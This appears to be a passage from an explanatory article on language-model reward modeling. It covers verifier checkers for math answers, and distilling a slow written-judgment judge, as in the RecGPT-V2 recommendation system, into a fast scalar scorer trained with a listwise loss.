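In another experiment, a checker had the correct answer and only had to decide whether the generator's answer was equivalent. This can be difficult when the answer is a matrix or a long formula. One model that gave its verdict without reasoning was right on 83% of a set of difficult cases, but training a 4B generator with it lowered the generator's average score from 13.3 to 9.5. With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, the score rose to 31.8. GPT-OSS-120B is a much stronger model, so its reasoning is only one possible explanation.

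These experiments have an important advantage over the creative-writing experiment because their final tests have correct answers, so a generator can't score well just because its judge and the evaluator have similar tastes. But they didn't include a one-token judge of the same size and family as a reasoning judge, so mathematics still lacks the comparison that Raychev and colleagues made for stories.

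### Can a slow judge train a fast scorer?

A team can use written judgments to label a sample of answers, then train a scalar reward model on the labels. In this approach, called distillation, the slow judge runs before reinforcement learning, and the fast scalar model scores the much larger number of answers generated during it.

*RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system of this kind for Taobao, a Chinese shopping app. Its generators predict what a user may want to buy and write short explanations for recommendations. Several evaluators each judge one quality of an output, such as relevance or accuracy. A final reviewer rates the output as superior, average or bad. An output with any serious fault is rated bad, and one without must do well on enough qualities to be rated superior.

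The RecGPT paper says this judge was not used directly in reinforcement learning because it was too slow and its three grades were too coarse to distinguish the better of two average outputs. If seven evaluators and a reviewer each wrote 1,000 tokens, judging one answer would take about 24 times as much computation as a scalar pass.

The fast scorer starts from the judge's own weights, with a scalar head in place of the output layer. It keeps what the judge has learned about quality but no longer writes anything. Training compares each output with all the lower-rated ones in its group:

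loss = −log( e^(its score) / (e^(its score) + sum of e^(score) over lower-rated outputs) )

Suppose a good output scores 0.9, an average one 0.6 and a bad one 0.2. The fraction for the good output is 2.46 / (2.46 + 1.82 + 1.22), or 0.45, and its loss is about 0.8. Raising its score or lowering the other two reduces the loss. With only one lower-rated output, this is the ordinary pairwise loss.

| System | Correct predictions in the top 30 | Explanations people rated highly |
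|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 26.3% | 36.0% |
| New system, scorer trained on outputs one at a time | 31.2% | 37.6% |
| New system, scorer trained on groups of outputs | 32.6% | 40.7% |

The last two rows show that training on comparisons of outputs in groups produced a better scorer. The gain over the previous system also reflects other changes to the generators and their prompts. The team didn't train a generator directly against the slow judge, so it isn't clear how much quality is lost by using the faster scorer.

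Like other fixed reward models, a distilled scorer can miss new kinds of mistake, which the slow judge might still notice by reasoning about them. The judge can therefore keep labeling a small share of the latest answers to help retrain the scorer. If it writes a 1,000-token judgment for one answer in 50, this adds about 60*N* operations per answer, roughly 1% of the 5,000*N* that the rest of training takes.
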